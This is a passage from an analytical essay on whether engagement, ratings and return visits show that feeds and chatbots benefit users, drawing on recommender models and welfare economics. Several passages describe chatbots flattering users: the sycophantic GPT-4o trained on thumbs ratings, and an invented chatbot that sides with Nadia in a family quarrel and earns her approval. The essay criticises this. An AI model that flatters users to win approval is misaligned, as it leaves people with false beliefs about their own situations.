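The sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The base rate, μ, covers visits unrelated to earlier sessions. α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session triggers through its moreishness, and α₂ is the number it triggers through its usefulness. β₁ and β₂ determine how fast the two effects fade, and the model assumes β₁ is larger.

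Suppose we measure time in days and set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1, the values in most of the paper's simulations. An evening of political quarrels has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and an evening of repair videos has an α₁ of 0.1 and an α₂ of 0.4. Right after the session, the quarrels raise the user's rate of visits by 1.7 a day and the repair videos raise it by 0.8. A day later, the quarrels raise it by 0.07 and the repair videos by 0.15. Each session triggers half a visit on average, so a company that counted return visits but ignored their timing would rate the two equally.

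The platform estimates these quantities by finding the values that make the recorded visit times most probable, given what each session contained. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will identify these values if the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions cover the whole range of content, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. The platform can then rank items by estimated usefulness alone.

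The researchers tested this only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by estimated usefulness gave these users the highest benefit possible in the setup. When usefulness and moreishness conflicted even slightly, ranking by both together gave them little more than half as much. When both effects faded at the same speed, the method could not separate them. That test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, and someone who opens an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users.

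Statistics can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but they can't show which one reflects usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues assume in their model that the slow effect does, because people should get bored with a product that only tempts them. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term return go together, but they concede that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet, and they leave long-term addiction out of the model.

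A craving for a companion chatbot would violate the assumption, because the formula only allows the effect of a past session to shrink. Suppose a lonely man has resolved to stop talking to his chatbot at night, but wants to talk to it more the longer he stays away. If his craving lasts for weeks, the method will probably count it as usefulness, and the more hooked he is, the more useful the chatbot will appear. The experiment that paid people to use their phones less suggests that habits can be this slow to fade, because participants were still using the apps less six weeks after the payment ended. If the platform allowed the base rate to vary with the time of day, Joel's visits at ten every night might be absorbed into it, and the method would not count them as evidence either way.

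Companies can also design products to bring people back, sometimes for good reasons. Anwar and colleagues mention a talk in which Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, explains how to make learning as addictive as social media. Someone who opens the app every day out of compulsion may still be learning a language.

Return visits have an advantage over clicks because they respond, though slowly, to poor content. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. They report that YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. In 2012, YouTube had also stopped maximizing clicks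 alone and added watch time, which lowered clicks at first and increased retention later.

The same review defines retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform", but Joel's case casts doubt on whether returning is an active choice. By this measure, engagement-based ranking is good for users, since platforms that kept some people on chronological feeds for months or years found that they came back substantially less. But people may return less either because a feed is worse or because it is easier to resist.

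### Satisfaction by session length

Surveys can help to settle this by asking people how they feel about the time they spent. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed with a moreishness of 8/9 and a span of 3/4 produces the same session lengths as one with these values swapped, which is worth far more to the user. A survey after each session could tell them apart, because it would show how satisfaction changes with length:

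Expected benefit of a session of t items = v × (expected number of wanted items among the t) − W × t

With v at 3 and W at 1, as before, the formula gives these results:

| Session length | Wanted items, moreish feed | Benefit, moreish feed | Wanted items, swapped feed | Benefit, swapped feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 8.4 | 13.2 |
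| 24 | 6.0 | −6.0 | 19.0 | 33.0 |

In the moreish feed, the expected number of wanted items never exceeds 6.4, however long the session, because a very long session mostly shows that the user couldn't leave. In the swapped feed, a long session mostly shows that she was still interested.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When moreishness exceeds span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if v is less than 2W it falls from the start. When span exceeds moreishness, satisfaction eventually rises, and if v is more than 2W it rises from the start. The factor of two comes from the case where moreishness equals span. Each additional item is then half wanted on average, so it has to be worth at least twice what the user gives up for it.

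A platform that found satisfaction rising and then falling as sessions got longer could conclude that its content is valuable but hard to leave, and might help people limit their sessions. It would need survey answers from long sessions to see this pattern. In the moreish feed above, satisfaction rises up to six items, so a company that surveyed only short sessions would draw the opposite conclusion. Short sessions can mislead in the other direction when a feed has low value and a long span, because satisfaction falls at first and rises later.

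The wording of the question matters too. If users report how much they got from the videos and ignore what they gave up, their answers leave out the last term of the formula. Satisfaction with the moreish feed would then level off at about 19 instead of falling, and the platform would see no sign of a problem. Asking whether the session was a good use of time comes closer to what the theorem requires.

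The theorem also applies to one user, or to users who are all alike. Retired people may have longer sessions than students before an exam and give up less for them. If a platform pooled their answers, satisfaction could rise with session length across the group while falling for every individual. To avoid this, the platform would have to compare each person's long sessions with that person's short ones. Pooling could also produce a flat curve, which may partly explain why the study of 86,402 app sessions found no relation between a session's length and how meaningful or problematic it felt.

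Kleinberg and colleagues suggest also asking people how much time they had wanted to spend. If a user wanted to watch four items on average but watched twelve, the eight extra items equal p/(1 − p), so p is 8/9. The four wanted items equal 1/(1 − q), so q is 3/4. The answer and the log together determine p and q, but not v.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making it a goal to reduce unwanted time, since people who never open the app have none. When better videos are also more moreish, as in the earlier example where v = 3 + p, the user still watches one unwanted item per session on the feed that is best for her. Making the feed duller to remove that item would lower her benefit from 9 to 8.

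### What platforms have learned by asking

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items when ranking content. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and Instagram has asked whether a short video was funny or entertaining. A platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users usually produces most of the clicks and comments.

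Several participants had found that survey answers differed greatly depending on whether the question asked if a post made the user angry or if it would make people angry. On five-point scales, hardly anyone chose less than 4, which may be why YouTube has used a scale that ran from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Few people answer any one survey question, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. The models also use engagement data, and one that predicts "worth your time" answers largely from viewing time would reproduce some of the errors the survey was meant to correct.

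Even so, these predictions can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also found that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

Survey questions about the product as a whole have proved much harder to use. Most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for a company to detect, and they typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. A company that tests changes for a week or two will therefore mostly see clicks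 move while satisfaction appears unchanged, even if each change makes users slightly worse off.

Some platforms wait until users start their next session to ask about the last one, to give them time to think about it, but people who leave for good never see the question.

### A trusted button as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use rare but explicit feedback to work out what more common actions mean. Their method treats whether a user values a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no fact, V, and treats clicks, replies and other actions as evidence about it. It aims to estimate the probability that V is true given everything the user did, and to rank tweets by that probability instead of by a sum of actions with weights the company picked.

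To link V to behavior, the designers choose one action whose meaning they trust, called the anchor. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users value almost none of the tweets they press it on. The method relies on three assumptions about the anchor. First, whatever else users have done, whether they value the tweet affects how likely they are to press the button. Second, pressing it doesn't affect any other action, which is reasonable because people usually press it last. Third, once someone has pressed it, their earlier actions, such as opening the tweet, give no further information about whether they value the tweet.

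Suppose, for example, that users press the button on 2 in every 1,000 tweets that they open but don't value, and never on tweets they do value. If they press it on 0.8 in 1,000 of the tweets that they open and reply to, then they don't value 40% of those tweets. If they press it on 0.2 in 1,000 of the tweets that they open and retweet, then they don't value 10% of those. A retweet is then much better evidence of value than a reply.

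The platform can't observe the rate of 2 in 1,000 directly, because it doesn't know which tweets people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimate it by comparing randomly chosen recommendations with ones chosen by the algorithm. Suppose people open 10% of the random tweets and 16% of the algorithm's, and the designers assume that people value 30% of the random tweets and 60% of the algorithm's. Solving two equations shows that people open 24% of the tweets they value and 4% of those they don't. The platform can then calculate the missing rate from the number of presses on opened tweets.

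The researchers applied the method to millions of Twitter users. It ranked a retweet as the strongest evidence of value, followed by a reply and then a click. By contrast, the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply 13.5 times the weight of a predicted retweet, though a company may also adjust its weights for how rare an action is.

The weakest step is the comparison of the two groups of tweets, which attributes every difference in behavior to value. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, its choices would get more clicks for reasons other than value, and the method would overestimate how strongly a click indicates value. The researchers acknowledge this and call the step a rough heuristic.

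The method should work better for posts that provoke users than for videos they watch compulsively. Tom might reply angrily to the post about the cycle lane and then press "See less often", and the model would learn that angry replies are poor evidence of value. Joel would never press it, because he doesn't object to any particular video. The model would learn from his clicks that he values what he watches. That may be true of each video, but the model would still miss the problem with how he spends his evenings.

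Anwar and colleagues combine a user's choices with her ratings. In the earlier example, the travel show had a choice score of 8.25 and a feedback score of 6.75. If a platform knew both scores and the weights behind them, it could calculate the show's enrichment, 6, and its temptation, 9. In practice it observes only choices and ratings, so it has to estimate the rest and assume that ratings give more weight to enrichment. Nadia's thumbs-up would mislead the platform, because she was mistaken about what the answer had given her.

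### Limits and breaks

Platforms learn less from controls about the people who don't use them. Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2021 internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts, which 0.72% of people turned on when it was off by default and 35% left on when it was on by default. Because the default made such a large difference, neither figure shows how many people want like counts hidden.

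The same caution applies to time limits. Someone who sets a cap on her own viewing shows that she expects to watch more than she wants to, unless someone steered her into setting it, as the researchers did in the experiment on digital addiction. Someone who doesn't set one may be content, may not know the option exists, or may wrongly expect to stop in time. The student who would quit TikTok only if everyone else did also has no use for a personal cap.

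What people do after setting a limit is more informative. If Joel sets a 30-minute cap and overrides it every night for a month, he has repeatedly tried and failed to stop, which points to compulsion. A user who overrides her cap once a week to finish a film doesn't show this pattern. The app or the phone may already have a record of these overrides.

Inserting breaks into a feed can reveal moreishness even if no user asks for them. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, replacing every tenth item with a break cuts the average session on the earlier moreish feed from 12 items to about 8.4. On the swapped feed, the average session stays at about 12 items and the user's benefit barely changes, from 15 to 14.9. A company could therefore show breaks to a random group of users and treat a sharp drop in session length as a sign of moreishness.

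Real breaks are less neutral than this, because a user may leave out of annoyance at the interruption or swipe past it without reading. The company would still need to ask the people who left whether they were glad they had stopped.

A company may also add breaks to increase use. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) model use and interest like predators and prey. In their model, heavy use exhausts a person's interest and her use then collapses, but a well-timed break prevents this by letting interest recover. Existing break tools rely on users to set them up, so Saig and Rosenfeld designed an algorithm that learns when to suggest a break to each person, with the goal of maximizing interactions over the long run. In tests on simulated behavior based on two real datasets, it clearly outperformed methods that considered only immediate engagement.

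A break reminder is weak evidence of what a company is trying to achieve, because it could help people who want to stop, keep people from tiring of the product, or do both. OpenAI announced such reminders in August 2025, in the same post that named return visits as a measure of success.

### When a signal becomes the target

Better signals are scarcer than clicks, so platforms have to fill the gaps with predictions, and ranking by those predictions favors items whose predictions are too high. Suppose a platform predicts survey answers with a correlation of 0.2 and shows only the top 1% of items. If the scores follow a bell curve, those items' predictions will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, but their actual survey answers will average only about 0.5 above it. That is still an improvement, but the rest of the apparent gain is prediction error.

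Content producers then respond to what platforms reward. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2019 Facebook found that groups based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran a substantial share of the most popular pages for Black, Christian and Native American audiences in the United States, mostly by reposting material that had already drawn high engagement. Users manipulate controls too. Twitter users have reported posts and accounts to help their own side, and some platforms now limit the influence of such signals or give users trust scores. If people commonly used "See less often" against political opponents, it would no longer be reliable evidence of what they want to see.

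A platform can distort its own evidence in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues note that a company could maximize its number of daily users by designing sessions that leave people wanting more, so that they keep coming back. Their own method is also vulnerable, though more subtly. It requires that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which would no longer hold if a platform used the method's estimates to choose new items and then updated those estimates with new visits. The company also chooses the survey questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe the practice of looking for an innocuous question whose answers would justify a more controversial decision, and former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

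Generative AI may lead users to give more feedback. Workshop participants thought people might tell an assistant what they want to see more or less of, but doubted that users who ignore simple buttons would write sentences. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes one way to control a recommender in ordinary language. Such requests would convey more than a button press and could express a wish about whole evenings, as Joel's would. But a request is still a stated preference, and a system that learned to satisfy its wording could miss what the user wanted.

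One safeguard is to keep some evidence out of the ranking formula and use it only as a check. Kleinberg and colleagues propose that a platform use its few survey answers to find out whether engagement and satisfaction rise together, and rely on engagement only where they do. The check is useful only if it stays independent. The thumbs ratings of the sycophantic GPT-4o were not independent, because OpenAI used them in both training and testing the model. A separate survey a month later might have given a different result.

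## When engagement and ratings count as benefit

A company that treats its metrics, however good, as a sign of benefit relies on the five-step inference from behavior to benefit. Each step needs a premise that isn't in the data.

| Step | Premise it needs | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The user did it or rated it highly | The log records a decision, not something the product did by itself, such as autoplay | How the company counts plays and minutes |
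| So the user wanted it | The act did not come from inattention, anger or an urge the user was fighting | Failed attempts to stop; replies on X that don't fit users' values |
| The want is welfare-relevant | It concerns the user's own life and doesn't depend on a false belief | The experiments with agreeable chatbots |
| So getting it benefited the user | The item delivered what the user wanted and cost less than it gave | The Facebook deactivation trials; regret over messages that Claude drafted |
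| So a higher metric means more benefit | The additional clicks or minutes resemble the earlier ones | The Kleinberg model; the Bing experiment; students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok |

The argument is weakest in the middle, where "wanted" shifts from a broad behavioral sense, which covers any deliberate tap, to a narrower sense that bears on well-being. A company needs evidence from outside the log to support the second and third steps.

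Defenders can reply that a company usually needs to know only which of two versions of a product is better, and errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of the time people spend on an app is unwanted. If a new version raises the total from 100 minutes to 106 and the unwanted share stays the same, wanted minutes rise from 75 to 79.5, so the metric ranks the versions correctly. But if the six extra minutes come from more insistent autoplay, wanted minutes stay at 75 and unwanted ones rise from 25 to 31. Time spent can therefore reliably rank two versions only if the difference between them doesn't change the unwanted share, and changes designed to raise engagement are the least likely to meet that condition.

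### Consumer sovereignty and paternalism

Another defense is consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should settle what is good for them as consumers. One reason for it is that people know more about their own lives than anyone studying them. A researcher who saw only that Mara watches 730 hours of videos a year might call her addicted, but she knows what her evenings are like and what else she could do with them. The other reason is that people have authority over their own lives, so overriding Mara's choice for her own good would be paternalistic even if the researcher were right about her.

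The economist Robert Sugden defends the argument from authority in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018). It allows policies that correct people's errors, but Sugden argues in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that those people must acknowledge the errors. Most consumers would probably admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes the important clauses stand out. Some economists support fuel-economy rules on the grounds that car buyers give too little attention to running costs, but Sugden thinks this doesn't justify the rules unless the buyers agree that they do so.

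By this standard, Joel has already given permission to help him watch less, because he admits that he watches too much and has tried to stop. Nadia hasn't, since she sees nothing wrong with the answer she approved. A company could still tell her that its chatbot tends to side with the user and ask whether she wants it to do so less.

Some critics think Sugden gives individual judgment too much authority. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied that welfare, meaning the kinds of lives people are able to have, matters most. In his review, *“The Community of Advantage” by Robert Sugden*, Godden expects many readers to question the book's moral relativism. He also finds it hard to reconcile Sugden's effort to do without absolute moral values with Sugden's claim that each person is the ultimate authority on their own interests.

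The objection to paternalism concerns what others may do to Joel, not whether his viewing is good for him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that people can study individual welfare without assuming that governments should impose whatever would increase it. A researcher may therefore conclude that Joel's second hour of viewing does him no good and still think that nobody should take it away. Joel's right to watch is also no evidence that watching benefits him.

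Consumer sovereignty is also harder to apply when a company arranges the options. Infante and colleagues discuss an example by Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, in which customers in a cafeteria take more of whatever the director puts in a prominent place. The director can't avoid influencing them, since the food has to go somewhere. A feed also has to put some post first, and the influence of its ranking can last. Users of X who followed new accounts while they had the algorithmic feed kept following them afterwards. Respect for users' choices therefore supports letting them choose how a feed ranks posts more than it supports inferring benefit from their clicks on a ranking they didn't choose.

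For chatbots, the worry about paternalism is that a company might train a model to push people toward what the company considers good for them. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and they warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own may disempower that user, even when the intent is good. They also consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are false. By that standard, a chatbot that leaves Nadia with false beliefs about her quarrel disempowers her even if it never contradicts her, so respecting users doesn't require agreeing with them.

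### Is there a true self to serve?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the person's own. Infante and colleagues challenge economists' use of that kind of assumption. They call the method "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. When a person's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without them, and measures welfare by how well the person satisfies those corrected preferences.

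When people choose inconsistently, the inconsistency alone isn't enough to tell which choice was the mistake. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose free snacks, such as apples or Mars bars, for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. This doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the better choice.

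Economists who purify preferences often define the right choice as the one a person would make with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine giving these powers to an ordinary cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. He now knows exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But there need not be a formula for weighing health against enjoyment, so his reasoning may not settle which to choose. If it doesn't, he makes no error by taking whatever is at the front, and his choices depend on the display as much as before.

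Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists. Identifying this agent with System 2 doesn't help. System 1 evolved first, and System 2 may have developed to help when System 1 gets stuck, so there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to have complete and consistent preferences of its own.

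A platform therefore can't assume that a user's plan at noon is what she really wants and that her choice at night is a lapse. She might plan to watch a documentary and then watch a comedy because she is tired, and the comedy may suit a tired person better. But Infante and colleagues concede that modeling two systems in conflict is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Joel's evenings follow the same pattern of trying and failing. Their critique therefore leaves the case for helping him mostly intact, and it counts much more against the idea that everyone's reflective self should overrule their clicks.

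The critique also applies to using regret to identify which choice was a mistake. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply to Hausman, who had argued that a man who cares about his health and deeply regrets eating cake probably prefers fruit. They picture the man regretting the cake while he looks at his waistline in a mirror and isn't hungry. If he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking him which of these selves is his true one doesn't settle the matter, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

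A survey the next morning therefore gives a different judgment, but not necessarily a better one. Someone with a meeting at nine may resent last night's videos, but be glad of them on a Saturday. Joel's wish to stop is more credible because it doesn't change in this way. He has it in the morning and when he talks to his wife, and he had it when he put the phone in the kitchen. A company could look for the same stability by asking users the same question at several times of day.

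Not everyone accepts that purification needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that structural rationality is enough to explain what purified preferences are. On this view, we could say something has gone wrong when Joel resolves every morning to stop and then carries on, without supposing that he has a perfect reasoner inside him. But he could make his attitudes fit by giving up either the videos or the resolution, so consistency alone doesn't tell a platform which preference to serve.

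### Opportunity instead of satisfied preferences

Sugden proposes valuing opportunity, the range of things a person can choose, instead of measuring satisfied preferences. He reasons that having more options is in a person's interest even if her choices are inconsistent. For example, a 30-year-old choosing a pension plan doesn't know whether she will spend the money on a cruise, on care in old age or on her children, but she has good reason to want a larger pension. A financial adviser can tell her so without deciding what should matter in her life. Sugden defends markets in a similar way in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, arguing that the case for them may survive even if coherent preferences play no part in the best explanations of how people decide.

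Minutes and ratings would then no longer matter in themselves, because they record what people did with their options, not how many they had. A chronological feed would be valuable even if only a few percent of users ever switched to it, since the others could switch whenever they liked. Removing it would take something from users even if engagement and ratings both rose. But a control that nobody can find would hardly count, because people can't choose an option they don't know about.

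Opportunity is a poor guide to benefit for people who want fewer options. Joel would be better off without the choice to watch at midnight, and he says he would give it up. Sugden accepts that people who expect such a conflict might want to limit their own future opportunities. He concedes that his book says little about self-control problems that people acknowledge, and that he was perhaps too casual in doubting how common they are. The experiment on digital addiction suggests that he was, because most of the people who could set limits on their apps did so.

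*Taking psychology seriously* objects that options are not enough, because people also need the capabilities that let them feel in control of what they do. Sugden replies that people can weigh a sense of control for themselves when they choose among their options, just as they can weigh health. But his reply assumes that they can still choose well, which a person with a compulsive urge doubts.

Other people's choices can also shrink someone's opportunities. Sugden acknowledges that markets can't be fair in this respect, because everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's range may grow or shrink with what others do. A student who joined TikTok because her friends had moved there can use everything the app offers, but she can no longer have a social life at her college without it. An opportunity standard that counted only the features inside the app would leave out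 that loss.

### Keeping choice as the standard, but not every choice

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard that relies on choices and doesn't need a true self. It separates the options a person is choosing between from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the time of day, the wording or the default. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y if she never picks y when x is available, whatever the conditions. When her choices conflict, the standard doesn't rank the two options, and Bernheim and Rangel accept the ambiguity.

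Suppose Mara and Joel can each choose, at breakfast or at ten at night, between an evening of videos and an early night. Mara picks the videos both times, so the videos are unambiguously better for her. Joel picks the early night at breakfast and the videos at ten, so neither is unambiguously better for him. Their logs are identical, but the standard distinguishes them by also using their breakfast choices, which the logs don't contain.

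Asking Joel which of his choices should count wouldn't settle the matter. If he answers at breakfast, he is again choosing at a distance from the videos, so his answer isn't impartial evidence that choices made at a distance are better. Some people would argue that his choice at ten is the better guide, because only then does he fully appreciate what the videos offer.

To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices when evidence shows that the person misperceived the options. This can happen if her attention or memory fails, if she forecasts the results wrongly, or if she has learned from experience more slowly than the available information allowed. For example, American visitors to Britain get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, and nobody would take this as a preference for being hit by a car. Applied to feeds and chatbots, the rule would exclude:

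- taps on a headline whose "advertisement" label the reader overlooked;
- clicks made so automatically that the user didn't notice what she was choosing;
- decisions to open an app by someone who keeps expecting to stay ten minutes and stays an hour, although the app shows her the totals;
- choices by young children, which Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating as inherently suspect.

They would also discard choices made in the presence of drug-related cues. They cite neuroscience evidence that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts a brain system that forecasts rewards, and they conclude that commitments a person made in advance are then a better guide. If a phone notification did the same to Joel, his choices at ten would no longer count. None of the feed studies described earlier shows this. A company could test for something similar by asking people before a session how much they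 expect to enjoy it and afterward how much they did. If Joel expects eight out of ten every night and reports four, he is forecasting badly.

Discarding a choice doesn't mean it was wrong. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake only if the person chooses differently under conditions that don't impair her. A reader who overlooked the label but would have opened the advertisement anyway made no mistake by opening it.

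Much of the engagement and rating data would remain. Tom read the post about the cycle lane before he replied, so his angry reply counts as a choice to reply, though not as a choice to see more such posts. The trapped student understands her situation, so her staying on TikTok counts as a choice to stay rather than leave by herself. A thumbs-up would also remain if the user wants comfort and knows that the chatbot flatters her.

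Nadia's rating is harder to classify. In Bernheim and Rangel's examples, people fail to process information that was available to them, but nobody had told Nadia that her chatbot would side with either sister. On a strict reading, her rating would therefore count, but only as approval of advice whose fairness she couldn't check. If the company had told her and she had forgotten, Bernheim and Rangel would discard the rating.

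Bernheim and Rangel also suggest, more tentatively, ignoring choices that don't form a coherent pattern. They consider a person who plans her spending over many periods but gives too much weight to the present. They prove that her best plan is the one she would choose at the very start, if we count only plans she settles in full at a single moment and exclude those she makes in stages. For Joel, that would favor a plan for the whole year over his 365 separate decisions. One reason is that his later selves can't choose how he spent earlier nights, so the analyst doesn't know how they would value them. But the result depends on excluding choices made in stages, which are the kind Joel makes every night.

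Bernheim and Rangel's framework gives some support to companies that rely on users' choices to judge benefit. They prove that if inconsistencies in people's choices are small, standard welfare analysis, which ignores the inconsistencies, gives approximately the right answer. The digital addiction study suggests that many users come close to meeting this condition, since the unwanted time was concentrated in a minority of them. But the proof is about which options people choose, and it doesn't show that minutes or thumbs-up rates measure how much those options are worth to them.

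Sugden doubts that the test for impaired choices is as neutral as it looks. In an experiment that Bernheim helped to run, people valued the same investment described either by its final payout or by its rate of return. If someone who misunderstood compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that both descriptions are accurate, and that people untrained in finance may not reason in a way that makes either answer right. Similarly, an app could tell Joel that he watches for two hours a day or for 730 hours a year. If the yearly figure made him set a tighter limit, the fact that he had misunderstood the arithmetic wouldn't show which limit he really wanted. The test is more convincing when someone is wrong about a plain fact, such as whether a page is an advertisement.

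### What each theory of well-being needs to know

These proposals concern which choices to count, but a theory of well-being also has to explain why satisfying the preferences behind them would be good for anyone. A simple preference-satisfaction theorist counts all of a person's actual desires, so before she calls longer sessions a benefit, she needs to know which desires the time satisfied and which it frustrated, including the desire to sleep and any wish to be rid of the habit. She also has to ask whether users would prefer a life with the habit if she accepts Parfit's restriction, or whether the product really appeals to them if she accepts Heathwood's.

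Ratings can help when users can see for themselves whether they got what they wanted, as with a recipe or a joke, but they help much less when users wanted to know the truth.

A hedonist needs to know how people feel over the whole day, compared with how they would have felt without the additional use. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, and a user can give it to a tax calculation that she found useful but did not enjoy. General questions about happiness have problems too. Infante and colleagues point out that people give more weight to whatever aspect of life they are attending to, so someone who has just answered ten questions about screen time may give it too much weight when judging her whole life. Bernheim argues that there are serious conceptual difficulties in treating well-being as directly measurable. Asking people at random moments how they feel would reduce the effect of attention,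 but it wouldn't settle what the numbers measure.

An objective-list theorist cares about what people used a product for and what that use displaced. Six more minutes a day of Portuguese lessons may be good for a user who finds them dull, while six more minutes of pleasant gossip may not be. She would learn more from the Facebook deactivation trial than from any engagement metric, although she would have to weigh participants' loss of news knowledge against their extra time with friends and family. She is the most open to the charge of paternalism, since she may call something good for people who don't want it, but she can believe this and still leave the choice to them.

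Hausman's view implies that engagement data is useful but not decisive evidence of benefit. As Infante and colleagues report it, well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, but preferences are usually good evidence of well-being because people mostly choose with reasonable beliefs about what will be good for them. The evidence is weaker when people hold false beliefs, knowingly act against their own interests, or choose under the influence of inattention, short-sightedness or addiction.

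### An invented product test

Suppose a company tests a new version of its chatbot by giving it to a random half of its users for a month. All the figures are invented. Average time rises by 6%, from 50 to 53 minutes a day. The share of ratings that are thumbs-up rises by 2%, from 80% to 81.6%. Average satisfaction after sessions longer than half an hour falls from 3.9 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the share of users who have set a daily limit rises from 4% to 5%. The last column of the table shows what would change if satisfaction had risen and fewer people had set limits.

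| View | Satisfaction down, more limits | Satisfaction up, fewer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Simple preference satisfaction | Mixed: more approved answers, but more users who want to cut down | Probably a benefit, if the answers were also what users wanted them to be |
| Hedonism | A warning, but no verdict without data on how people felt | Some evidence of benefit, still to check against the rest of the day |
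| Objective list | No verdict without knowing what people learned, did or gave up | Still no verdict |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Conflicting choices for more users; no evidence yet of which version users would choose | Fewer conflicts, but still no choice between versions |
| Sugden | No conclusion about benefit; check whether users lost any options | The same |

None of these views supports treating the two rises as proof that users are better off. The simple preference-satisfaction theorist comes closest, but she has to know how strong the conflicting desires are to reach a verdict. Suppose that the new version makes 99 of every 100 users better off by 0.2 units each, a total of 19.8, and harms the one who newly sets a limit. The new version is better overall if it harms that user by 10 units and worse if it harms him by 30, but the four figures are the same in both cases.

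Satisfaction may have fallen without any session getting worse. If people stay longer, some sessions that used to end after 28 minutes now pass the half-hour mark. Suppose that 100 long sessions used to average 3.9, and that 20 more, which had always averaged 3.3, now count as long. The average falls to 3.8 although every session is as satisfying as before. To rule this out, the company should compare satisfaction after all sessions in the two groups, or compare each user's answers with their previous ones. A rise in satisfaction would be more impressive, because it would have happened despite the addition of these less satisfying sessions.

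The number of users who set limits also depends on how easy the limit button is to find. If the new version displays the button more prominently, more people may set limits without wanting the product any less. If the company has moved the button into a submenu, a fall in limits shows only that the button is harder to find. Sugden would count that as a lost opportunity, even though the figure looks better. Under Bernheim and Rangel's standard, a user who sets a 30-minute limit and then overrides it has made two conflicting choices, and the override counts as much as the limit unless something impaired one of the choices.

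Bernheim and Rangel would also notice that the company assigned each user a version, so nobody in the test chose between the two. The company could let people use both for a week, explain how they differ, and ask which one they want for the next month. It should repeat the question at different times of day, in case the answers change. If nearly everyone, including those who had set limits, picked the new version every time, those choices would give a defender of consumer sovereignty much better grounds for calling it an improvement than the 6% rise in time spent.

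Even the reversed result would not rule out flattery. A version that agreed with users more often could lengthen conversations, raise ratings and satisfaction, and give people no reason to set a limit. Nadia would contribute to all four improvements. The simple preference-satisfaction theorist would object if Nadia had wanted an honest answer, and the objective-list theorist would object if she now understood her sister less well. The hedonist would object only if the quarrel, or another result of the bad advice, made Nadia's life less pleasant. To detect the problem, the company would have to test whether the new version gives both sisters the same verdict. None of its four measures shows this.
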